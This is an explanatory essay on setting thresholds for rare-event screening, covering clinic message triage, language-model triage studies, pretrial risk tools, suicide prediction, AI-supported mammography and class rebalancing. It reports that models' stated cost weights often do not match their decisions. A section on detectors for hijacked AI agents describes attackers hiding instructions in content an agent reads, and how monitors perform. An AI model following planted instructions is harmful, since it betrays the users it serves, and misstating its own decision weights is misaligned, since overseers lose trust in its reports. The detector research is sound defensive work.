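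The calculation for a threshold on scores also needs the base rate. With one emergency per 1,000 messages, a message that scores exactly 2 has a probability of about 0.73%, so a clinic with its threshold at 2 treats a miss as 135 times as bad as a false alarm. If emergencies become ten times rarer, leaving the threshold alone raises the implied ratio to about 1,350, which amounts to a decision to protect each patient more.

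Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used the same method on language models in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They asked models for the probability that a patient in a written case needed emergency care, and separately for a recommendation. They then found the cost ratio that best explained the recommendations. The ratio differed between models and changed with how much reasoning a model did, although the harm to the patients was the same.

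The researchers began with a test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, which had recognised only about 48% of clear emergencies while wrongly referring about 10% of other cases. GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly ran on, ranked the cases well, which suggested that much of the problem was the threshold for referral. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies. Lowering the threshold alone should also have increased unnecessary referrals, but they didn't increase, so the model had probably also been applying its own estimates inconsistently. The researchers couldn't reproduce ChatGPT Health itself.

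Asking a model what ratio it uses is no substitute for this calculation. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), four model configurations made diagnoses with the option to defer. The costs the models reported accounted for 24% to 60% of their decisions, while the costs inferred from their behaviour accounted for 61% to 82%. The models often reported giving misses more weight than their decisions implied.

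Writing the ratio into the instructions does not guarantee that a model will apply it. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, gave four older models the records of 768 patients and varied the stated cost ratio, trying three wordings with each model. The answers shifted the right way for both kinds of error, and in the right order, in only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording. Larger numbers mostly had the same effect whichever error they described, although the models' internal activity reflected which error was worse. The more capable models in the triage study followed stated ratios better. GPT-5.4 kept close to them, while Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough.

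Sometimes the instructions leave out a cost. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes a student who may drop out. Failing to help costs 1,000, but the cost of unnecessary help isn't given. Without it, there is no way to set a decision threshold, so the right response is to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. Small models learned to do this with training. Most software for screening rare cases doesn't have this option and acts on whatever cost ratio its default threshold implies.

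### The smoke-detector principle

Evolved defenses involve the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that fear, pain, cough and fever often occur when they aren't needed because a false alarm does little harm and a miss can be fatal. Suppose that fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories and gives complete protection, and that a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. Fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 100/10,000, or 1%. This is the cost rule with a cost ratio of 99, because fleeing uses 100 calories even when there is a lion, so a miss loses only 9,900 more than fleeing would, compared with 100 for a false alarm.

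Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, but that figure applies to noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to be lions, so the share across all responses would be lower, though most could still be false alarms even if the system is well set. A high false-alarm rate is therefore weak evidence that a protective system is badly set. The principle also explains why doctors can usually suppress a cough or a fever safely, and why doing so is occasionally disastrous, as with pneumonia after surgery.

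*Error management theory* applies similar reasoning to human judgement, and treats some apparent biases as ways of avoiding the more harmful error. But someone can act as if a lion is there without believing it is. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) uses a mathematical model and an experiment to separate beliefs from choices. When one kind of error was more harmful, people avoided it by making more of the other kind. A bias in thinking could also distort beliefs, but in the model beliefs often still evolved in the right direction unless the bias was strong. A clinic can likewise keep its probabilities accurate and lower its threshold for acting. If it inflated the probabilities instead, its staff could no longer tell a 1% risk from a 30% one.

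The principle justifies tolerating false alarms only while they do little harm and the response works. It can't supply the clinic's cost ratio, because natural selection favours reproduction, not patients' welfare. It also doesn't prevent neglect of rare cases. Where lions are disappearing, a rustle is less likely to be a lion, so following the same rule means staying put.

### Costs without limit

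Setting an infinite cost on a miss, on the grounds that a human life has no price, would make the software useless, because any message with any chance of being an emergency would need a reader. The clinic couldn't even decide which message to read first, since a 1% chance of an infinite loss has the same expected cost as a 90% chance. A very large finite cost causes a similar problem, because the threshold approaches zero as the cost ratio grows. With one emergency per 1,000 messages, a ratio of a million makes the message screen flag over 99% of ordinary messages.

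In practice, a missed case isn't infinitely worse than a false alarm, because staff time has other uses. Suppose that a message takes three minutes to read and that every 5,000 hours of the clinic's other work save one life. Reading 100,000 false alarms takes 5,000 hours that could have saved a life, so a miss is at most 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, even if it is certain to be fatal.

Weighing a missed case is harder when the possible harm has no obvious upper limit. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $10 and threatens a catastrophe if the victim refuses. The stranger can name a catastrophe large enough to make paying the better bet, however small a probability the victim assigns to the threat. Philosophers call the willingness to follow such reasoning *fanaticism*.

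One reply is to cap how much any catastrophe can count. But near the cap, a disaster that kills ten times as many people hardly counts as worse. Another reply is to treat very small probabilities, say below one in a million, as zero. This fails badly for screening. If each of ten million messages has a one in two million chance of being an emergency, a clinic that ignores them all should expect to miss five emergencies. The clinic could apply the cut-off to the whole batch instead, but then the answer depends on how it groups the messages. Some philosophers accept fanaticism because the alternatives look worse. Avoiding it means that, at some point, a vastly greater harm has to count for less than a smaller one that is only slightly more likely.

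Most screening decisions don't depend on settling this dispute. A 0.1% chance that a patient is in danger is an ordinary risk. Dismissing it as a Pascal's mugging is a mistake, because the probability is neither minute nor speculative and the harm is finite.

### A price or a right

Any cost ratio, however high, implies that preventing enough false alarms justifies missing a case. At a ratio of 1,000, preventing 1,001 false alarms justifies one miss. Some moral philosophers disagree because they hold that small inconveniences to many people never add up to one person's death. On their view, a patient in danger has a claim to attention that the convenience of staff can't outweigh.

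*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) defends a related right for people subject to automated decisions. A rule learned from data fits some people badly, and adding a single case to the data can change which people those are. When the risk of harm is high, decision-makers shouldn't presume that the rule suits the person they are deciding about. What they owe that person depends on how much the decision accounts for individual circumstances, how uncertain it is and how much harm it could do. People can invoke the right without proving that the rule got their case wrong, and the right doesn't forbid such rules.

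Rights of this kind don't remove every trade-off. If reading false alarms only delays replies about prescriptions, a right to attention may be enough to justify reading them. But if it takes a crisis worker away from another patient in danger, both patients have the same claim, and the clinic has to compare numbers again. A right to face no risk would also require the clinic to read every message, just as an infinite cost does. A workable right has to guarantee a definite level of care, such as a limit on the share of emergencies that the screen may miss. Unlike protection under a fixed cost ratio, that guarantee doesn't shrink when fewer other people are in danger.

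## False alarms and the case against low thresholds

Guaranteeing any level of care means accepting false alarms. With one emergency per 1,000 messages, the message screen must flag 15,934 of every 100,000 messages to catch 84% of emergencies, so about one flag in 190 is real. At three minutes a message, crisis workers would spend almost 800 hours reading flagged messages to find 84 people. If emergencies became ten times rarer, catching 84% of them would mean only about one flag in 1,900 was real.

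Critics of low thresholds can agree that a missed emergency is terrible. But they object that a flag that is almost always wrong can't justify doing anything serious to the person flagged, and that staff who receive too many flags stop reading them properly. If they are right, a clinic that lowers its threshold may harm more people and find fewer emergencies.

### The likelihood-ratio bound

In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) makes this case about tools that help US judges decide whether to detain defendants before trial. Some of these tools label defendants as high risk for violence. Pollanen asks how informative that label has to be before it is right even half the time.

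By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flag is right are the prior odds times the flag's likelihood ratio (sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate):

precision / (1 − precision) = likelihood ratio × base rate / (1 − base rate)

The left side rises with precision, so a precision of at least α requires

likelihood ratio ≥ α / (1 − α) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

For a precision of one half, α / (1 − α) is 1. In most US jurisdictions, police arrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before their trial. At a base rate of 3%, half the flags are right only if the likelihood ratio reaches 97/3, or about 32. The ratio has to reach 99 at a base rate of 1%, and 999 at the clinic's 0.1%. The proof doesn't depend on how the tool works, so the bound applies to a judge's intuition as well as to a neural network.

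Pollanen puts the likelihood ratio of current tools at 2 to 6. One of them, COMPAS, flagged 39.6% of the defendants in a Florida county who were later re-arrested for a violent offence and 9.2% of those who were not, a ratio of 4.3. About 47% of its flags were right, but the base rate there was 17.3% because the data used a broader definition of violence. At a base rate of 3%, the same ratio would make only 12% of flags right. A court that detained everyone flagged would then lock up eight or nine people for each violent offence it prevented.

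Recalibration can't close this gap. It adjusts a tool's scores so that a stated risk of 10% comes true about 10% of the time, but it keeps the defendants in the same order. A threshold on the new scores flags the same people as the matching threshold on the old ones, so the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate and their ratio don't change. Recalibration is still worth doing, since a judge learns more from "12%" than from "high risk".

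Raising the threshold increases the likelihood ratio but lowers sensitivity. If one message in 1,000 is an emergency, the message screen would need a threshold of about 4.2 for half of its flags to be right, and at that threshold it would catch 1.5% of emergencies.

One objection is that courts can observe re-arrests only among the people they release. If judges detain the most dangerous defendants, the true base rate is higher than the recorded one and the bound is easier to meet. Pollanen replies that even if the base rate were twice as high, at 6%, the required ratio would still be about 16.

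The bound makes high precision unattainable with weak evidence, but imprecise flags can still be useful. Pollanen borrows the 50% standard from the civil-law test of "more likely than not", but only as an analogy. If missing an emergency is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should read a message that has a 0.1% chance of being an emergency. Detention calls for much stronger evidence because a false alarm takes away someone's freedom, but Pollanen doesn't rule out using predictions for milder measures.

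### Detectors for hijacked AI agents

The same arithmetic applies to new kinds of monitoring. AI agents use tools such as e-mail and payment services, and an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested software that checks the record of an agent's tool calls for signs of hijacking.

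One detector, a simple statistical model that used tool names and ten features of the agent's behaviour, had an AUROC of 0.879. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen hijacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The base rate doesn't affect it, because it always compares one hijacked session with one ordinary session.

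The researchers set the threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new sessions the detector caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of ordinary sessions, a likelihood ratio of about 4. If attackers hijacked 2% of sessions, the detector's precision would be 7.6%. A security team would get 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision would fall to 0.4%.

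Precision also depended heavily on the mix of harmless sessions. The detector flagged 11.8% of plain harmless sessions but 38.7% of *hard negatives*, harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. At the same 2% base rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were plain and 3.9% if all of them were hard negatives. The 7.6% figure comes from a test set in which 27% of the harmless sessions were hard negatives. A false-alarm rate measured in one place may therefore be badly wrong in another. A clinic for chronic pain would probably get more false alarms than one for acne, even if emergencies were equally common in both.

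Published tests rarely allow for this. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of similar detectors. They found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and that none of the evaluations varied that share.

Better evidence can greatly raise precision, but it's hard to predict where it will. A detector given the full text of each session raised no false alarms in the test, but it had mostly learned the templates used to generate the synthetic data, and it did no better than chance on a second set of sessions. The AlignmentCheck monitor uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, its precision at a 2% base rate would be 32% on one set of sessions and 5.4% on the other.

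### Why false alarms do not simply add up

In *Learning to Live with False Alarms*, Drummond and Holte defend high false-alarm rates, assuming that three errors do three times as much harm as one. That assumption fails once staff run out of time, because each extra false alarm can then take their attention away from a real emergency.

Suppose the clinic receives 100,000 messages a month and its workers have time to read 2,323 of them. With its threshold at 2, the screen flags exactly that many, so the workers read every flagged message and find 50 emergencies. If the clinic lowers the threshold to 1, the screen flags 15,934 messages. Workers who read them in order of arrival get through about 15% and find about 12 emergencies, so the more cautious threshold leaves about 38 fewer people with a chance of help.

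Workers who read the highest scores first would avoid this loss. They would read the same 2,323 messages and find the same 50 emergencies as before, so lowering the threshold would achieve nothing. In practice, the number of staff determines the threshold. According to *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, health systems that use suicide-risk scores choose their thresholds based on capacity and how well the intervention works, as well as accuracy. A clinic whose queue is already full has to hire more readers or give them better evidence if it wants to catch more emergencies.

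Even staff with enough time may stop paying attention. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency of people who receive many false alarms to skim or dismiss later ones. If workers recognise all 50 emergencies among the 2,323 flags at the higher threshold, but only half of the emergencies among the 15,934 flags at the lower one, they find only 42 at the lower threshold. Pollanen mentions research in which the number of people judges detained hardly changed after a widely used pretrial tool was introduced, and suggests that judges may sense how little they can learn from a flag, though there are other possible explanations.

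The harm to people who are wrongly flagged varies even more than the burden on staff. A patient may never know that a worker read an ordinary message because it was wrongly flagged. But a compulsory psychiatric admission, a police referral by an AI company or a week in jail can do lasting damage to someone who was never in danger or dangerous. These harms should be weighed against the harm of missed cases, and they justify a higher threshold.

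False alarms can also fall mostly on one group. Where police patrol more heavily, harmless people collect more arrests and other recorded risk factors. Pollanen gives an example with ten risk factors and two groups that commit violent offences at the same rate of 3%. Each factor appears in the records of 15% of harmless people in the less policed group and 35% in the more policed one. The same tool then has a precision of 64% in the first group and 11% in the second. In the Florida data, COMPAS wrongly flagged 14.2% of Black defendants and 4.9% of white defendants, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

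### Suicide prediction and mammography

Researchers disagree sharply about whether software should predict suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies and found likelihood ratios of 6.5 to 9.9. In the studies that followed patients over time, about 6% of flags for suicide and 17% of flags for self-harm were right. In the general population, where about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, a likelihood ratio of 10 means that only 0.1% of flags would be right.

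Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They would rather hospitals assessed the needs of every patient who has self-harmed and offered them all effective aftercare. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, describe a 1983 study in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* reports that guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using risk assessments to predict suicide.

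False alarms and missed suicides call for opposite changes to the threshold, although critics often mention them together. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* gives figures for the first seven days after discharge. Flagging the 5% of patients with the highest scores would catch 41% of deaths, with a precision of 0.19%. Flagging the top 20% would catch 79%, but precision would fall to 0.09%.

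Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply that whether a precision is too low depends on what follows a flag. They cite an economic model of US primary care in which safety planning and telephone calls were worth their cost at a precision of only 0.07% for suicide deaths, or 0.8% for attempts. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, required 0.2% for deaths or 1.7% for attempts. The 0.1% that critics cite for the general population would therefore be enough to justify the calls, but not the therapy.

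Spittal and colleagues answer that a cost-effective programme can still leave out more than half of the people who later die, many of whom would have benefited. That is a good reason not to deny anyone basic care because of a low score, but a weaker reason against using scores to decide whom to phone first when staff can't phone everyone. However, in 2024 Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had measured how using a suicide prediction model in practice affects patients.

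Breast screening has a similar base rate but much less conflict over false alarms. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. The AI system scored scans from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read nearly all the others.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report that radiologists with AI support recalled 1,110 women for further tests and found 338 cancers. With standard screening, they recalled 1,027 and found 262. The number of false alarms was almost equal, at 772 with AI support and 765 without. AI support also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

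A screening programme can also miss cancers that surface before the next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, with 1.55 of these cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its test for showing that AI support wasn't substantially worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without.

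The table compares recalls in the AI-supported group with the pooled results for predicting suicide. The base rate for breast cancer includes cancers found at screening and those found later.

| | Suicide prediction | Mammography with AI support |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.7% in a year | 0.8% in about two years |
| Sensitivity | 45% | 80.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1.5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 9.9 | 54 |
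| Precision | 6% | 30.5% |

The base rates are nearly the same, so almost all the difference in precision comes from the strength of the evidence. A tumour is often already visible on the day of the scan, while a suicide depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. Seyedsalehi and Fazel note that tools that predict future events rarely perform as well as the best tools for diagnosing existing disease.

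The AI system's flags were far less precise than the recalls. It sent 3,800 scans for a second reading, and at least 91% of these were false alarms, even if all 338 cancers were among them. This did little harm because a flag only led another radiologist to look at the scan. Radiologists also felt free to disagree. They were told to recall every woman in the highest-risk group unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9%.

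A recall is more serious than a second reading. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* lists anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures among the harms of a false recall. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble) or deaths from breast cancer. The extra cancers found are encouraging, but the trial can't show how many lives were saved by finding them.

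### Staged tests

A flag that leads only to a second look is the first stage of a longer test. Adding stages can overcome the likelihood-ratio bound, because the likelihood ratios of independent tests multiply. Two tests are independent in this sense if the result of one does not help predict the result of the other, both among emergencies and among ordinary messages.

Suppose the clinic sets its threshold at 1 and automatically sends a short question to every patient whose message the software flags. If 90% of patients in danger and 5% of the others give a worrying answer, that answer has a likelihood ratio of 18. The flag has a ratio of 5.3, so the flag and a worrying answer together have a ratio of about 95.

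| Per 100,000 messages | Emergencies | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the software | 84 | 15,850 | 0.5% |
| After the question | 76 | 792 | 8.7% |

Crisis workers now read 868 messages instead of 15,934. Raising the software's threshold until it caught the same 76 emergencies would have left about 9,600 false alarms. The patients' answers reduce false alarms further because they add new information.

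A second stage of this kind can only remove flags, and some of the flags it removes are for real emergencies. The clinic now misses 24 out of 100 emergencies instead of 16, and it needs a separate rule for patients who don't answer. Losses grow quickly when weaker tests are combined. Three independent tools as good as COMPAS would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 80, enough for a precision of 71% at a base rate of 3%. But each tool catches only 40% of the people it is meant to find, so all three would flag only 6% of them.

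Those tools wouldn't be independent anyway, since they would all rely on criminal records. In the clinic, a second program that reads the same words as the first will tend to wrongly flag the same messages. If it flagged 40% of the first program's false alarms instead of 5%, workers would get 6,340 false alarms and precision would be 1.2%.

People who see the first result aren't fully independent either. Sánchez reviews experiments in which people read scans much less accurately when the AI gave wrong advice. The MASAI radiologists read each scan before they turned on the AI's marks, but they could already see its risk score. Hernström and colleagues intended this, hoping that readers would be more suspicious of high-risk scans and less suspicious of low-risk ones. Showing the score may have helped overall, but it also makes it harder for a reader to catch a cancer the AI scored as low-risk.

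Staging fails when the first stage discards too many real cases. *The prediction of suicide in severe mental illness* describes OxMIS, a tool that could spare 74% of patients a full assessment by ruling out everyone with a predicted risk below 1%. In a test on 16,387 people, 62 of the 139 suicides were in the group it ruled out, where no later stage could have found them. The yearly risk of suicide was about 0.5% in that group and 1.8% among the people it flagged, only about three and a half times as high.

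### Matching the response to the evidence

A clinic can also respond differently to different scores, and each response has its own cost ratio and therefore its own threshold. The message screen's flags divide as follows, again assuming 100 emergencies per 100,000 messages.

| Score | Emergencies | Ordinary messages | Flags per emergency | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 34 | 13,577 | 399 | Automatic message with a crisis number |
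| 2 to 3 | 34 | 2,138 | 64 | A worker reads the message |
| Above 3 | 16 | 135 | 9.5 | A worker reads it at once and telephones |

With this arrangement, workers read 2,323 messages, no more than with a single threshold of 2. Another 34 people in danger get at least some response, and nobody faces a drastic intervention because of a weak signal.

But the score measures the software's confidence that there is an emergency, and a patient who scores 1.5 may be in as much danger as one who scores 4. An automatic message may be far too little for that patient. The approach works only if the mild response helps, and 13,577 people who receive a crisis number they don't need may learn to ignore it. The approach is also of little use when only a drastic response would be effective. A clinic can sometimes avoid that problem by using the mild response to gather evidence, as the automatic question did.

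### Predicting for larger units

The bound is easier to meet when the class is less rare, and a developer can sometimes make the class less rare by changing what counts as a case. For the train wheels that Drummond and Holte discuss, a case could be an axle, a carriage or a whole train instead of a single wheel. If one wheel in 100,000 is about to fail, about 0.8% of trains with 800 wheels have such a wheel. Drummond and Holte suggest that a similar change helped earlier researchers detect telephone fraud when they classified days of phone use instead of single calls.

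For the clinic, the larger unit could be all of a patient's messages in a month. Suppose each patient sends ten messages, and one patient in 100 sends a single emergency message. The base rate rises from 0.1% of messages to 1% of patients, and the likelihood ratio needed for a precision of one half falls from 999 to 99.

But the false-alarm rate rises too. If the clinic flags every patient who has at least one message above a threshold of 2, each patient has ten chances to trigger a false alarm. The screen then flags about 21% of patients who aren't in danger and 59% of those who are. Precision is 2.8%, hardly better than the 2.2% for single messages.

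The larger unit helps much more if the evidence accumulates. If a patient in danger showed independent signs of it in all ten messages, averaging the scores would place the two groups 6.3 standard deviations apart instead of 2, and the screen would make almost no errors. Real patients probably fall between these extremes. Larger units also make sense when one response covers the whole unit with little extra work, as when a mechanic inspects every wheel on a carriage during the same stop. They offer no advantage when someone still has to search the whole unit for the fault and the search takes as much work as the false alarms it replaced.

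Predictions over longer periods are also less useful for urgent decisions. Spittal and colleagues give a base rate for self-harm of 6.5% in the year after discharge from a psychiatric hospital and 2.1% in the first four weeks. A prediction of self-harm will be right more often if it covers the whole year, but staff deciding whom to see this week need the four-week prediction.

Spittal and colleagues propose a different change of target. Software could look for treatable problems that raise a patient's risk, such as substance use or low mood. These are much more common than suicide, so the same quality of evidence gives far higher precision. A patient treated for one of them also benefits even if they would never have attempted suicide. This approach would do little for someone in danger tonight, who still needs a worker to read the message.

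## What imbalanced training data does, and whether rebalancing helps

The argument that a screen may correctly ignore rare emergencies holds only if the screen's probabilities are accurate. The message screen's probabilities were defined to be accurate, but real software has to learn its probabilities from labelled messages, very few of which are emergencies.

Many developers respond by *rebalancing*, which means changing the training data or the training process so that rare cases count for more. This usually makes the software flag more cases, but also makes its probabilities wrong. In most of the recent comparisons, lowering the threshold for flagging a case catches as many rare cases without distorting the probabilities.

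### Relative rarity, absolute rarity and hidden subtypes

*Mining with Rarity* (Weiss, 2004) distinguishes relative rarity, where a class makes up a small share of the data, from absolute rarity, where the class has few examples. If one message in 1,000 is an emergency, a clinic that has labelled 10,000 messages has about ten emergencies to train on, while a company that has labelled ten million has about 10,000. Emergencies are equally rare in relative terms in both datasets, but only the clinic's also has absolute rarity.

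More data fixes absolute rarity. Software can't learn the many ways people describe being in danger from ten emergencies, but it might from 10,000. Collecting more data doesn't change relative rarity, so the software still needs a lower threshold or better evidence to catch emergencies that look like ordinary messages. Weiss adds that relative rarity can also hinder learning. An algorithm that examines one clue at a time may miss a combination of clues that points to a rare case, because each clue alone appears mostly in ordinary cases. A different algorithm may solve that problem when more data doesn't.

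Rare subtypes within a class are harder to deal with. Suppose 2% of emergencies come from patients who have taken too much of a medicine and calmly ask about the dose. A set of ten emergencies has an 82% chance of containing no such message. More data helps only if it includes enough of these messages. A clinic that sampled at random would need about five million messages to find 100 of them, so it would do better to search for them directly. Weiss describes an experiment on artificial data in which the software learned the rare subtypes well only after the researcher had balanced the subtypes as well as the two classes. In real data, people may not know that a subtype exists, and software that missed every calm overdose question would lose at most two percentage points of sensitivity.

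Labelling errors also do more harm to a rare class. Suppose about one in 1,000 messages is an emergency, and staff wrongly label one in 1,000 ordinary messages as emergencies. About half of the messages labelled as emergencies are then ordinary ones. Collecting more data with the same error rate doesn't change that share.

### What rebalancing does to the probabilities

Suppose the clinic has 100,000 labelled messages, 100 of them emergencies. With *random undersampling*, it deletes ordinary messages at random until only 100 of them are left, which discards 99.8% of the data. With *random oversampling*, it copies emergencies until there are 99,900. This keeps all the data, but the copies contain no new information, and the software may memorise them.

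Both methods teach the software that half of all messages are emergencies. By Bayes' rule, the correct odds for a message are its likelihood ratio times 1/999. Software trained on balanced data learns the likelihood ratio times 1, so its odds are 999 times too high. The order of the messages stays the same, but the probabilities change enormously:

| Score | Correct probability | Probability after balancing |
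|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 98% |

*SMOTE*, a method from 2002, invents new emergencies instead of copying old ones. It takes a real emergency, picks one of the five most similar emergencies and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

new example = first + λ × (second − first), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

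If the two messages have 20 and 60 words and λ is 0.25, the new example has 30 words, and its other features are also a quarter of the way from the first message to the second. Like copying, SMOTE inflates the odds, but it also changes what emergencies look like in the training data. Some of the invented examples may be impossible, such as a patient halfway between having and not having a diagnosis.

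*Class weights* multiply the penalty for errors on emergencies during training, here by 999, without changing the data. In a simple model this has the same effect as making 999 copies of each emergency.

*Logit adjustment* works on the logarithm of the odds, called the logit. The log of the posterior odds is the log of the prior odds plus the log of the likelihood ratio, so subtracting the log of the prior odds leaves only the evidence. A developer can do this after training and still keep the original probabilities, or build the shift into the training penalty so that the model learns adjusted outputs directly. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) lists the method among the usual remedies for deep neural networks that must recognise many rare classes.

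If balancing works as intended and the threshold is 50%, all these methods make the screen flag messages that score above about 1. The clinic could get the same result from the original probabilities by flagging every message with at least a 0.1% chance of being an emergency. Balancing the classes therefore amounts to choosing a cost ratio of 999. Weiss warns that researchers often overlook this change in the assumed costs when they balance the classes to help the software learn more about the rare one.

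### Restoring the true base rate

A clinic that has resampled its data can correct the probabilities afterwards. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives the standard formula for a learned probability p:

corrected probability = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × s)

Here r is the true base rate divided by the base rate in the training data, and s is the same ratio for ordinary messages. With a true base rate of 0.1% and balanced training data, r is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and s is 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Software trained on the balanced data gives a message that scores 2 a probability of 88.1%. The corrected figure is

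0.881 × 0.002 / (0.881 × 0.002 + 0.119 × 1.998) = 0.0073

or 0.73%, which matches the table.

The formula works only if the base rate is known and hasn't changed, and if the cases within each class look the same before and after resampling. Random deletion and copying meet the second condition on average, but SMOTE doesn't. Liu measured the *expected calibration error*, which is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For one type of model trained with SMOTE, the error was 0.090 before the correction and 0.096 after it. Recalibrating the model on real cases that Liu had kept out of training reduced the error to 0.026. Recalibration needs more real cases of the rare class than a clinic with ten emergencies has.

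### Rebalancing compared with moving the threshold

Distorted probabilities might be acceptable if rebalancing helped software tell rare cases from common ones. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues tested this in logistic regression, a simple and widely used model. They simulated 24 settings with base rates of 30%, 10% and 1%. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE did not systematically improve AUROC, the chance that a rare case scores higher than a common one. At a base rate of 1%, the rebalanced models typically overstated the odds at least 90-fold, close to the 99-fold error expected from Bayes' rule.

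The researchers also built models to predict which ovarian tumours were malignant, using records of 3,369 women. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. With a 50% threshold, an ordinary model detected 31% of the cancers in the test data. Rebalancing the training data raised this to around 70%, and so did lowering the threshold to 19% without rebalancing. Both approaches had similar false-alarm rates, between 22% and 26%.

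Much of the software that hospitals now use is more complex than logistic regression, so *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested rebalancing on a range of models. It used ten clinical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients, with base rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. Rebalancing typically lowered AUROC by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and raised the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities, by 0.029 to 0.080. In a model for detecting undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people in the data had, undersampling left AUROC at 0.83 but raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184, which is worse than the 0.038 that would result from predicting a 4% risk for everyone.

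Undersampling clearly improved ranking in one case, predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where it raised a model's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. But the model's Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118, and its average precision across levels of sensitivity fell. Andersen and colleagues tested only full balancing, and milder rebalancing might do less damage.

Training on the original data doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities either, so a clinic has to check them whether or not it rebalances. A model of cardiovascular deaths had a Brier score of 0.201 without resampling, although only about 3% of the patients died. SMOTE improved this to 0.176 but reduced the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.62.

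#### How much damage each method does

Liu's study compares rebalancing methods across five datasets and two kinds of model that combine many decision trees. The average calibration error was 0.052 without rebalancing, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. In the most imbalanced dataset, which had 34 rare cases and 70 times as many common ones, undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395.

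Liu blames this mainly on the tiny training set that undersampling left, because another model trained on about 50 cases did equally badly. However, those 50 cases were also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a small sample from that of a false base rate. A model that predicted 50% for every case would have had an error of about 0.49. Without resampling, the error was 0.008, which is still more than half of that dataset's base rate and eight times the 0.1% threshold that an emergency screen might use.

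Liu is more favourable to SMOTE than the clinical researchers. SMOTE raised the average AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867, which Liu considers worth a small loss of calibration. Recalibration then reduced the calibration error to 0.021, but the AUROC fell back to 0.848. Liu didn't recalibrate the models trained on the original data, so we can't tell from the study whether SMOTE contributed anything to the final result.

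#### Where SMOTE still seems to help

The most favourable recent evidence for SMOTE comes from Musayev (2026), in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, which compares methods on 45 tasks. Musayev chose each threshold on separate validation data to maximise F1, the score that combines precision and sensitivity. Tuning the threshold raised F1 by 0.059 on average, and combining SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised it by 0.076. The averages by model type give a different impression:

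| Model | Gain in F1 from a tuned threshold | Gain from SMOTE and a tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 |
| Small neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 |

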